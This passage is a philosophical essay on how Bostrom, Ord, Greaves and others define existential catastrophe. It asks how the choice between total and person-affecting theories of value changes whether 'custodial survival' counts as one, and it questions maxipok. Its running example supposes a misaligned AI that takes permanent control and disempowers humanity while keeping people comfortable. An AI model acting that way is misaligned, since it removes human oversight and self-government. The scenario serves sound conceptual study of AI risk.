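# Existential catastrophe as lost potential: the theory of value behind the definition and its effect on AI risk estimates

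## What do Bostrom and Ord mean by an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely or permanently destroys most of what its future could have held. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), gave the term its present meaning. It now comes up regularly in debates about emerging technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers often try to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

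The term "existential catastrophe" covers much more than extinction. Suppose that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, takes permanent control of the world. It kills no one. It keeps a human population on Earth, well fed, healthy and safe from war, perhaps more comfortable than most people are today. These people raise children, make friends and write books, but they decide nothing of consequence. The AI uses everything else within its reach, eventually including the resources of other star systems, for projects of no value to anyone. This is a case of custodial survival, in which people go on living but AI systems control what happens.

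This future is an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's definition and Ord's. In the chapter of *The Precipice* on unaligned AI, Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity", but could easily be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. One of his illustrations is *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's 1947 story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Ord allows that the system that took over might happen to produce a good or decent future. Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe therefore depends largely on what the AI does afterwards, and in the case above it wastes nearly everything.

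### How the wording changed

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classified risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a group, or all of humankind) and how severe the harm is. A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Already in 2002, Bostrom used "terminal" for both death and harms that cripple people irreversibly and radically reduce their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His smaller-scale examples include a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement. He used this classification to define an existential risk as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

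Bostrom reworded both halves of the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The first half became "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". "Premature" matters because every civilisation ends eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy. Bostrom counts humanity's end as a success if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. The second half became the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that was implicit in the word "potential" in the 2002 definition.

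The top of the grid's scale also moved from "global" to "pan-generational", a category for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. Here Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

Ord first defined the term differently. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, and it would be odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe afterwards. But the concept is meant to cover exactly this kind of event. They therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction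 of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100 units, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has a 60 percent chance of flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 60 units. A regime that cuts the chance to 3 percent lowers the expected value to 3, and this is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later flourishes anyway. If the remaining chance then disappears, the expected value falls to 0, and on this definition humanity has suffered a second catastrophe. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI takeover that people had a small chance of reversing.

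In *The Precipice*, Ord returned to the idea of potential and gave a much shorter definition, in which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction no longer has its own clause, and Ord treats it as the most obvious of several ways to destroy potential, alongside an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

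The short definition doesn't say how much potential must be lost. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Convergence Analysis' comparison of the definitions, quotes Ord as requiring that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". He deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague and allows for a remote chance of recovery. By this standard, permanently losing a third of the future's possible value would be serious, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. Ord also chooses not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

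A comfortable future can count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. On Ord's view, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, then anything that fixed the present state of affairs for ever would be an existential catastrophe. He grants that this may sound strange, and in a passage that Convergence Analysis also quotes, he compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-term result may still be disastrous. The comparison helps to explain why custodial survival can be an existential catastrophe even when it is comfortable. The comparison is limited, though, because the uneducated child grows up and personally bears the loss.

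### Who "humanity" includes

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and suggests that "intelligent" here means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He doesn't limit the word to our biological species because the boundaries of a species have no particular connection with what people have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or modified themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, this need not be a catastrophe, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they had become. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation could itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord also uses the word broadly, to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

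The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

So human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. If the last humans gave way to worthy successors who flourished for millions of years, their extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. Custodial survival is one even if billions of people live out their lives in safety.

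### Bostrom's four classes

The 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes, each defined in relation to technological maturity. Bostrom uses this term for capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills everyone |
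| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines that lack consciousness replace biological intelligence |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys what humanity has built |

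These categories replaced the ones Bostrom proposed in 2002, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs were sudden extinctions, and crunches were futures in which human life continues but never develops much further. Shrieks were futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Whimpers were futures in which such a civilisation gradually loses the things that people value. The old categories match the new ones only approximately.

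Custodial survival belongs under flawed realisation rather than stagnation, even though the people in it may never run a laboratory or build a spacecraft. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to cover all Earth-originating intelligent life, and he adds in a note that a superintelligent-machine civilisation able to invent the relevant technologies rapidly would already count as technologically mature. An AI powerful enough to take over the world and settle other star systems would presumably meet that standard, so "humanity" in the paper's sense would have reached maturity even if no human being had any part in it.

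The result must also be both irremediably and dismally flawed. By "irremediably" Bostrom means that nobody can feasibly put the situation right later, and in this case nobody can take control back from the AI. By "dismally" he means that the outcome allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise within reach, and the AI wastes nearly all of it. He divides flawed realisation into ephemeral realisation, where a good beginning is bound to decay, and unconsummated realisation, where mature technology exists but no one puts it to good use. Custodial survival is unconsummated from the outset. His 2002 list includes a very similar case among the shrieks, "flawed superintelligence", in which a badly programmed system takes over and pursues the wrong goals.

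Bostrom thinks some judgements of this kind are uncontroversial. His example is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. Almost anyone would call that a dismal use of humanity's potential. In custodial survival, the capabilities also go unused but the people are doing well, which makes agreement much harder to reach.

If every human life in this case stayed exactly as it was, with the same comforts and the same lack of control, but the AI also filled other star systems with enormous numbers of happy, conscious minds, most of the value that was possible might then exist. By Bostrom's definition, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe, unless human self-government is itself a large part of the value at stake. The classification would therefore depend on lives that the people in custody would never come across.

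Bostrom argues that the non-extinction classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they too would do crushing harm across almost all future generations. Maxipok, his rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, does not distinguish between the classes. "Comparable" is weaker than "equal", and he says only that the losses are potentially similar. Custodial survival still fits this account awkwardly. The 2013 grid describes crushing harm as death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". People who live more comfortably than their grandparents did have suffered such a reduction only by comparison with a better future that might have happened, and other people would have lived much of that future.

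### Whose loss?

Whether custodial survival should be classed with extinction depends on what makes one outcome better than another. Philosophers call a theory of this an axiology, and the relevant disagreement is about people who do not exist yet.

Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, describes a couple deciding whether to have a child. For the couple themselves, the advantages and drawbacks cancel out. The child would almost certainly have a good life and would harm no one. The couple decide against it for some unimportant reason. Few people would think they had done anything wrong, but is the world worse for their decision?

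On an impersonal view, a good life adds value whether or not the person living it already exists or will exist anyway, so the world is worse if a couple does not have a child who would have had a good life. The simplest impersonal theory is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in all lives ever lived. If each parent has a welfare of 50 and the child would have had 50 as well, the total is 100 without the child and 150 with it. The total view does not by itself oblige anyone to have children. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that an axiology ranks outcomes, and that it takes a further theory to say what people must do.

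On a person-affecting view the world is no worse, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. The parents are as well off either way, and there is no child to be badly off. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson also argued, as Broome explains, that existing can't be better for the child than not existing. If it were, not existing would be worse for the child, but nothing can be worse for someone who never exists, because they have no level of well-being. The neutrality about making happy people has a limit, since most people would think it wrong to have a child certain to live a short life of nothing but pain.

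Both positions have known problems. The total view implies that for any population, however happy, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, a result that philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. The person-affecting intuition is hard to maintain when there are three options. Suppose that the couple could have a child with an excellent life, have no child, or have the same child with a good but less excellent life. If adding a person is neutral, the first and third options are each exactly as good as the second, so they should be as good as each other. But the first is plainly better than the third, because the child is better off. Broome, who shares the intuition, concludes that this simple version must be false and that any workable version must be weaker.

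Custodial survival raises the couple's question on the scale of a civilisation. Most of the potential it destroys is the good lives of people and successors who will now never exist. On the total view, each of those lives is the same kind of loss as the couple's child, and there are vastly more of them. Bostrom assumes this for simplicity in his 2013 paper, where he gives a life the same value whether it already exists or is yet to come. On a person-affecting view, those who never exist have lost nothing, so only the effects on particular people count: the control and opportunities they lose in the takeover, against the comfort and safety they get. Violent extinction would still be terrible on that view, since it would kill about eight billion people, but custodial survival is no longer obviously comparable.

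Bostrom saw this difficulty in 2002. He observed that many people alive today would very much like to live to see an advanced future. If a future is desirable largely because they are in it, one that arrives after they have died is much less desirable. On that reading, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom wrote that defining "desirable" by reference to people now alive raised "a profound axiological problem", which he did not try to resolve there.

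## Where do judgements about value enter the definition?

Some critics think that the standard definitions implicitly settle this question about value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise the sum of welfare. Strong longtermism holds that, in some decisions, people should choose whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of life beyond the human is valuable. If they are right, anyone who calls custodial survival an existential catastrophe has taken a side on whether possible people count, perhaps without noticing.

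People who say this may mean only that custodial survival belongs in the category. They may also mean that it is about as bad as extinction, or that preventing it deserves more effort than almost anything else. A person can accept one of these claims without the others. Someone could put custodial survival in the category and still think it much less bad than extinction, or think the two equally bad but too hard to prevent to deserve much money.

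### What Bostrom assumes

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom points out that nobody can say how serious a risk is without some standard for evaluating outcomes. An adviser might use a client's preferences, but Bostrom wants to know what society's priorities ought to be, so he needs an ethical standard. He works with a simplified theory of value and doesn't try to settle any basic disagreement about axiology. In this theory, lives usually have significant positive value, and their values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. The value of a life of a given length and quality doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. A person-affecting view conflicts with the last assumption. Bostrom says his assumptions "could be relaxed", and he later looks briefly at ethical outlooks that don't share them.

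None of these assumptions appears in the definition. Bostrom uses them to estimate how much future value an existential catastrophe would prevent. His most cautious estimate ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. If biological humans spread through the accessible universe, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of human life. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

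Later estimates vary just as widely. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill list scenarios that range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if it settles the Milky Way and creates conscious digital minds. They point out that the largest scenario tends to dominate any average. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected total. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculative scenarios.

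These numbers matter most for the claim about priority. On Bostrom's cautious figure, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, but saving them matters that much only on an impersonal view.

Bostrom recommends maxipok for people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and says that there are clearly other moral ends. Even impersonal concern may not be enough to justify giving existential risk sole priority. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that this would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided in value, but that many actions can improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk.

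### The descriptive and evaluative classes

Of the four classes, Bostrom regards human extinction and permanent stagnation as purely descriptive, because whether humanity has died out or permanently failed to reach technological maturity is a question of fact. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are evaluative, because someone has to judge how much of the available value humanity has lost. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. Anyone can see without a value judgement that a black hole is not a democracy, but nobody can classify some other cases without one. Custodial survival is a kind of flawed realisation, so classifying it requires a value judgement.

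For the descriptive classes, Bostrom classifies an outcome as an existential catastrophe without judging whether it is bad. He counts every premature extinction as one, even though some extinctions might be "relatively benign" on some theories of value. He also writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. For instance, one might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. So someone who thinks a painless extinction would be no loss can still agree with Bostrom that it would be an existential catastrophe.

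Putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't make them equally bad, which weakens one of Cremer and Kemp's objections. They consider a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this future and near-term extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would refuse to treat the two as morally equivalent. Their objection does apply to Bostrom's further claim that the classes of existential catastrophe are "of comparable seriousness", which needs support from a theory of value.

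The objection still has some force, because a descriptive line can be drawn for evaluative reasons. Bostrom draws the line at technological maturity because a mature civilisation could create astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who saw no value in creating more people would have much less reason to draw it there.

Even the concept of extinction may involve a value judgement. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how people ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what they mean by "humanity", which in turn depends on what they value about humans. If people gradually became digital minds, two observers might agree on all the physical facts but disagree about whether humanity had ended.

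Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, had already called Bostrom's 2002 definition "thoroughly normative" and argued that no fact could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist might think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist might think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. The same problem affects Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which Convergence Analysis quotes. One is a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion. A sincere believer in that religion might think humanity had fulfilled its potential.

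Torres also describes a case that the definition seems to leave out. Engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, kill every human, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and on a transhumanist reading it has fulfilled its potential, so no existential catastrophe has occurred. On a person-affecting view, this would be among the worst events imaginable, because everyone alive has been killed. So a definition based on potential can exclude terrible harms to existing people, as well as include futures that do them little harm. Torres tentatively suggests tying the definition to the present population and any future population that "we care about", which makes the value judgement explicit.

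Bostrom responds to moral disagreement by including doubtful cases. If people know what will happen but reasonably think it might be existentially bad, he would count it as an existential risk even if it later turned out to be harmless. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, there would still be a risk that the future they chose was dismally flawed. By this reasoning, a person undecided between the total view and a person-affecting view could call custodial survival an existential risk, as long as they took the total view, or another theory that condemns custodial survival, seriously enough to worry about that outcome.

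### Greaves's benchmark

Greaves tries to make the definition more exact by comparing events with extinction. She too wants to include futures in which people survive, so she uses extinction only as a benchmark. Her definition counts any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe, whether or not humanity dies out. Deciding whether custodial survival counts now requires a judgement about how bad it is.

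Greaves then considers two ways to measure how bad an event is. One is to look at what the event actually leads to. On this version, an event would be an existential catastrophe if it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, which she measures by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. People who had just lived through an AI takeover could not be sure it was an existential catastrophe, because it might turn out to be temporary. Trivial acts could also count. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and this slightly changes who is born and leads, through a chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call the help an existential catastrophe, though she doesn't think the result is clearly wrong.

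The other way is to measure the loss of expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did in 2015. In simplified notation, Greaves's version says that an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand. E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through extinction. The loss from C has to exceed a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

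In the earlier example of a totalitarian regime, the takeover caused a loss of 57 units and extinction would have caused a loss of 60, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the regime had left humanity a 10 percent chance of flourishing, the loss from the takeover would have been 50 units, or 83 percent of the loss from extinction. The takeover would then count with α at 50 percent but not at 90 percent.

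Greaves adds a refinement to distinguish catastrophes from bad news. In a case she calls *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over and most people's lives become grim, but a resistance movement gives them hope. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. If everyone else found out, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and the discovery only revealed it. To get this result, Greaves calculates E(C) from what the event would cause and ignores what it would merely reveal, an operation she calls counterfactual imaging.

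She also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, a sadist could cause an existential catastrophe by creating an astronomical number of tortured people this century, even if everything then returned to normal. Such an event might be just as bad as extinction, but it is unlike the real-world cases the concept is meant to cover.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions refer to potential rather than expected value, and Greaves considers three readings of the word. On one reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. The problem is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. A more realistic example is a dictatorship that people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. It will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but the best possible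 future is as good as it was before, so on this reading humanity's potential is undiminished.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because it would exclude many of the scenarios that people worry about, such as permanent global dictatorship. These scenarios are catastrophic precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course.

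On the remaining reading, potential is expected value. It falls when an event makes good futures much less likely, even if they remain possible. Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, understood this way, are theoretically equivalent to definitions based on expected value. She would prefer to drop "potential" from the official definition.

This doesn't commit anyone to the total view, because the inequality contains no account of what makes a future valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". When a reader complained online that their definition seemed to rely on something close to utilitarianism, one of the two replied that what counts as a catastrophe depends on the moral framework but isn't tied to any particular one. In the same discussion, someone on their side said they had left value "deliberately subjective".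 A person can use a person-affecting theory in the inequality as easily as the total view.

### When the benchmark fails

The definition can still fail under some theories of value. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She says that this follows naturally from the total view, but that it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies. Theories that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not support this assumption, and some people think that humanity harms other species so much that its early extinction would be an improvement.

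If they are right, the inequality counts too many events as existential catastrophes. If extinction would be neutral, E(X) equals E(now), so the right side is zero and any event that permanently makes the future even slightly worse is an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the right side is negative, and even an event that changes nothing counts as one.

Greaves concedes that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad. If it isn't, the concept would probably need a different benchmark. She doesn't say which, because that is likely to depend on why extinction isn't so bad. If the reason is the harm people do to animals, for example, one could measure catastrophes against the value of human lives alone. She also thinks people who don't find extinction terrible will still want a concept of existential catastrophe, and will probably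 apply it to some of the other cases, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology.

A person-affecting view can count extinction as bad. Greaves and MacAskill write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that, in the spirit of such views, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", because nobody exists afterwards to be worse off. This leaves out the people who die in the extinction. If they would otherwise have had good years, even an immediate and painless extinction deprives them of those years, so the benchmark still applies, though it is far smaller than on the total view.

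### A worked example

We can use Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives to show how much depends on the theory of value. Suppose an AI takes over and lets everyone now alive live comfortably to a normal age, but limits births so that the population eventually settles at 10 million. People then live in custody for a billion years. Ten million people at a time, each living 100 years, gives 10¹⁴ lives, or 1 percent of Bostrom's estimate. If these lives are as good as the lives people would have had otherwise, then on the total view custody loses 99 percent of the future's value, compared with 100 percent for extinction. On that view, custody is therefore an existential catastrophe by either of Greaves's thresholds, and almost as bad as extinction.

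If only existing people count, and each of the eight billion has 40 years left to live, extinction would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. Comfortable custody would not shorten their lives, so it would fall far below the threshold. This assumes that losing control does not make their lives worse, and that a good future would not have given them much longer lives. If losing control did make their lives worse, it would have to remove more than half of the value of their remaining years to cross the threshold with α at 50 percent.

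A third event shows the opposite pattern. Suppose a plague kills 95 percent of the people now alive, but the survivors rebuild civilisation within a thousand years and lose none of its long-term prospects.

| Event | Share of value lost, counting all future lives equally | Share of value lost, counting only existing people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Comfortable custody of 10 million people | 99 percent | 0 percent |
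| Plague that kills 95 percent of people, followed by full recovery | Less than 0.001 percent | 95 percent |

Both columns use the same inequality and the same facts, but they differ on every event except extinction. Counting only existing people also reverses Parfit's judgement about nuclear war, because killing the first 99 percent of people becomes 99 times as bad as killing the last 1 percent.

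The 99 percent figure depends on all of Bostrom's simplifying assumptions, including the ones about adding lives and about timing. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in the number of lives added the same amount of value. Going from one life to 10¹⁶ takes 16 such increases, and custody would still achieve 14 of them, so it would keep 87.5 percent of the value. Or suppose that value counted for 1 percent less with each year of delay. For a population of constant size, the next hundred years would then contain about 63 percent of all future value. A takeover that left those years unchanged could destroy at most about 37 percent, which is too little to meet either threshold.

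Whether custody counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how large the future would otherwise have been. With α at 90 percent, custody in this example would no longer count if the AI kept 100 million people instead of 10 million. If it kept eight billion people for a billion years, there would be eight times as many lives as in Bostrom's cautious estimate, and on the total view the takeover would look like an enormous improvement. But compared with his estimate of 10⁵² lives, the same eight billion people living the same lives would account for less than one part in 10³⁵ of the possible value.

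A person-affecting view can also count future people. Greaves and MacAskill argue that futures under a superintelligent AI differ from extinction because they will probably contain a large population whether they go well or badly. Improving the lives of that population matters on a wide range of theories, including many that see nothing bad in extinction as such. Someone who holds such a theory might rank custody below extinction if it were miserable for generation after generation. That ranking is harder to defend on the strictest person-affecting views. Different people would probably be born under AI control than in a free future, so those born in custody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been only if their lives were so bad that it would have been better never to exist. Greaves and MacAskill's argument gives no reason to think that comfortable custody is nearly as bad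 as extinction.

### Is impersonal value built in?

"Built in" is too strong a description of the definitions' wording. Bostrom's descriptive classes don't imply that the events in them are bad, and "potential" and "expected value" are compatible with almost any theory of value. The phrase is more accurate for the claim that comfortable custody is nearly as bad as extinction, which holds only if the missing lives count or the end of human self-government is a great loss for some other reason. Bostrom also states the impersonal view as a premise of his argument for giving existential risk overwhelming priority.

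Cremer and Kemp grant that Ord's definition and the expected-value definition are, at least in theory, more neutral about value than Bostrom's, but they argue that this neutrality is lost in practice. Ord spends much of the last chapter of *The Precipice* on humanity's expansion into space, for example, and he counts an unrecovered collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why a permanent return to life without agriculture should be so terrible for someone who cares mainly about virtue, freedom or equality. They see an advantage in Bostrom's explicit transhumanism, because readers can more easily notice it and disagree.

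The examples an author chooses don't fix the meaning of a definition, so this criticism applies more to how people use the concept than to the concept itself. Cremer and Kemp have a stronger argument about the order of events. Ord wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and only then to begin a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. But people have to know something about humanity's potential before they can tell what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the obvious reply that almost nobody wants an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter, whatever they value. This reply works well for extinction but much less well for comfortable custody, because people disagree about whether that outcome is terrible.

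Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would be lost. A purely descriptive definition would partly do this. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested that such a definition might have advantages, but she is not convinced. She points out that people with different values will disagree either about which events count as existential catastrophes or about how bad those events are, and she doesn't think either disagreement is clearly better for discussion. For estimating probabilities, however, agreement on which events count seems more useful, because two people can then estimate the probability of the same thing.

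Some recent work on AI risk combines the two approaches. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines existential AI risk as the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, but it distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment. It considers people disempowered when they have permanently lost both meaningful influence and the means of regaining it. Custodial survival therefore counts as disempowerment whether the survivors are miserable or content, and whatever one thinks about the people who will never be born.

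## Is lost potential as bad as extinction if future people count fully?

If future people count fully and the total view is correct, comfortable custody of 10 million people in the worked example loses 99 percent of the future's value and looks very much like extinction. But the remaining 1 percent is also enormous by the same standard. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, it is 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand for every person now alive.

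Even an event that permanently removed 30 percent of the future's value would be as bad as losing 3 × 10¹⁵ lives, but Ord's definition wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe. Someone who simply adds up welfare has no obvious reason to group extinction with all drastic losses and put everything milder in a separate group. The grouping makes sense for them only with the further empirical assumption that nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless.

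### Maxipok and smaller changes

Maxipok depends heavily on this assumption. People who follow maxipok compare options only by how likely each is to lead to what Bostrom calls an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. They ignore how good the OK outcomes would be and how bad the catastrophes would be.

Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out existential catastrophe, so a follower of maximin would plan as if humanity were doomed, and Bostrom writes that we should then all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He calls maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", meant to help altruists set priorities. His earlier work on "astronomical waste", the value lost when humanity fails to use the universe's resources, made a stronger claim. As *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it, minimising existential risk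 should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who hold the total view and are neutral about risk.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that the long-term future matters most but questioned the step from there to maxipok. He used the term "trajectory change" for a lasting shift in how the world develops. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example. Writing the US Constitution was a smaller one, because the document could easily have been different and is now hard to change. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped up progress, since someone else would have invented it later. Bostrom had argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, but he had not compared it with other trajectory changes.

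In an e-mail reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom pointed out that his concept already covers many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. He said the concept is more useful the more sharply likely scenarios fall into "two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many plausible scenarios vary continuously in value, people need "a more complicated calculation". He thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. But he granted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and change the long-term outcome by corresponding amounts.

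He also warned that weakening a principle until it amounts to "do what is best" makes it more likely to be true, but the result is "perfect sterility".

### Splitting an action's effect in two

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise claim they call Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of that difference is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one peak at or near zero, another at some high value, and very little between them. If so, people may be able to shift probability from one peak to the other, but they can't move it into the gap.

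To see why this matters for maxipok, they split the effect of any action x into two parts:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The letter b stands for a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control. Pₓ is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if the person does x, and P_b is the corresponding probability under the baseline. Kₓ is the expected value of the future if the person does x and humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K_b is the corresponding value under the baseline. ΔEVₓ is the total improvement in expected value over the baseline from doing x.

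The formula assigns an existential catastrophe a value of zero, so the expected value of doing x is PₓKₓ and the expected value of the baseline is P_bK_b. The right-hand side is the difference between them, rearranged. MacAskill and Assadi call (Pₓ − P_b)K_b the existential impact, because it comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. They call Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) the trajectory impact, because it comes from making the future better or worse when no catastrophe happens.

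Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the future would then be worth 100 units. Raising the chance to 81 percent adds 1 unit of expected value. Keeping the chance at 80 percent but raising the future's value to 102 units adds 1.6. The second option is better, yet a strict follower of maxipok would choose the first. If Dichotomy is true, such conflicts should rarely matter, provided that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and that differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

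MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a choice about world government. They imagine that advanced bioweapons have made small terrorist groups able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times.

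Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government. The expected value is then 0.99 if governments do nothing and 0.95 if they unite. In the formula, the existential impact of uniting is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5 percent loss is far too small to count as drastic. In *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi describe this as saving the world "in a way that makes it worse".

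The example does not depend on discounting future people, and the 5 percent loss grows with the number of future lives. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, uniting loses the equivalent of 4 × 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. The numbers are invented, and uniting would be the better choice if it reduced extinction risk by more than 5 percentage points. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does.

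### Do likely futures fall into two groups?

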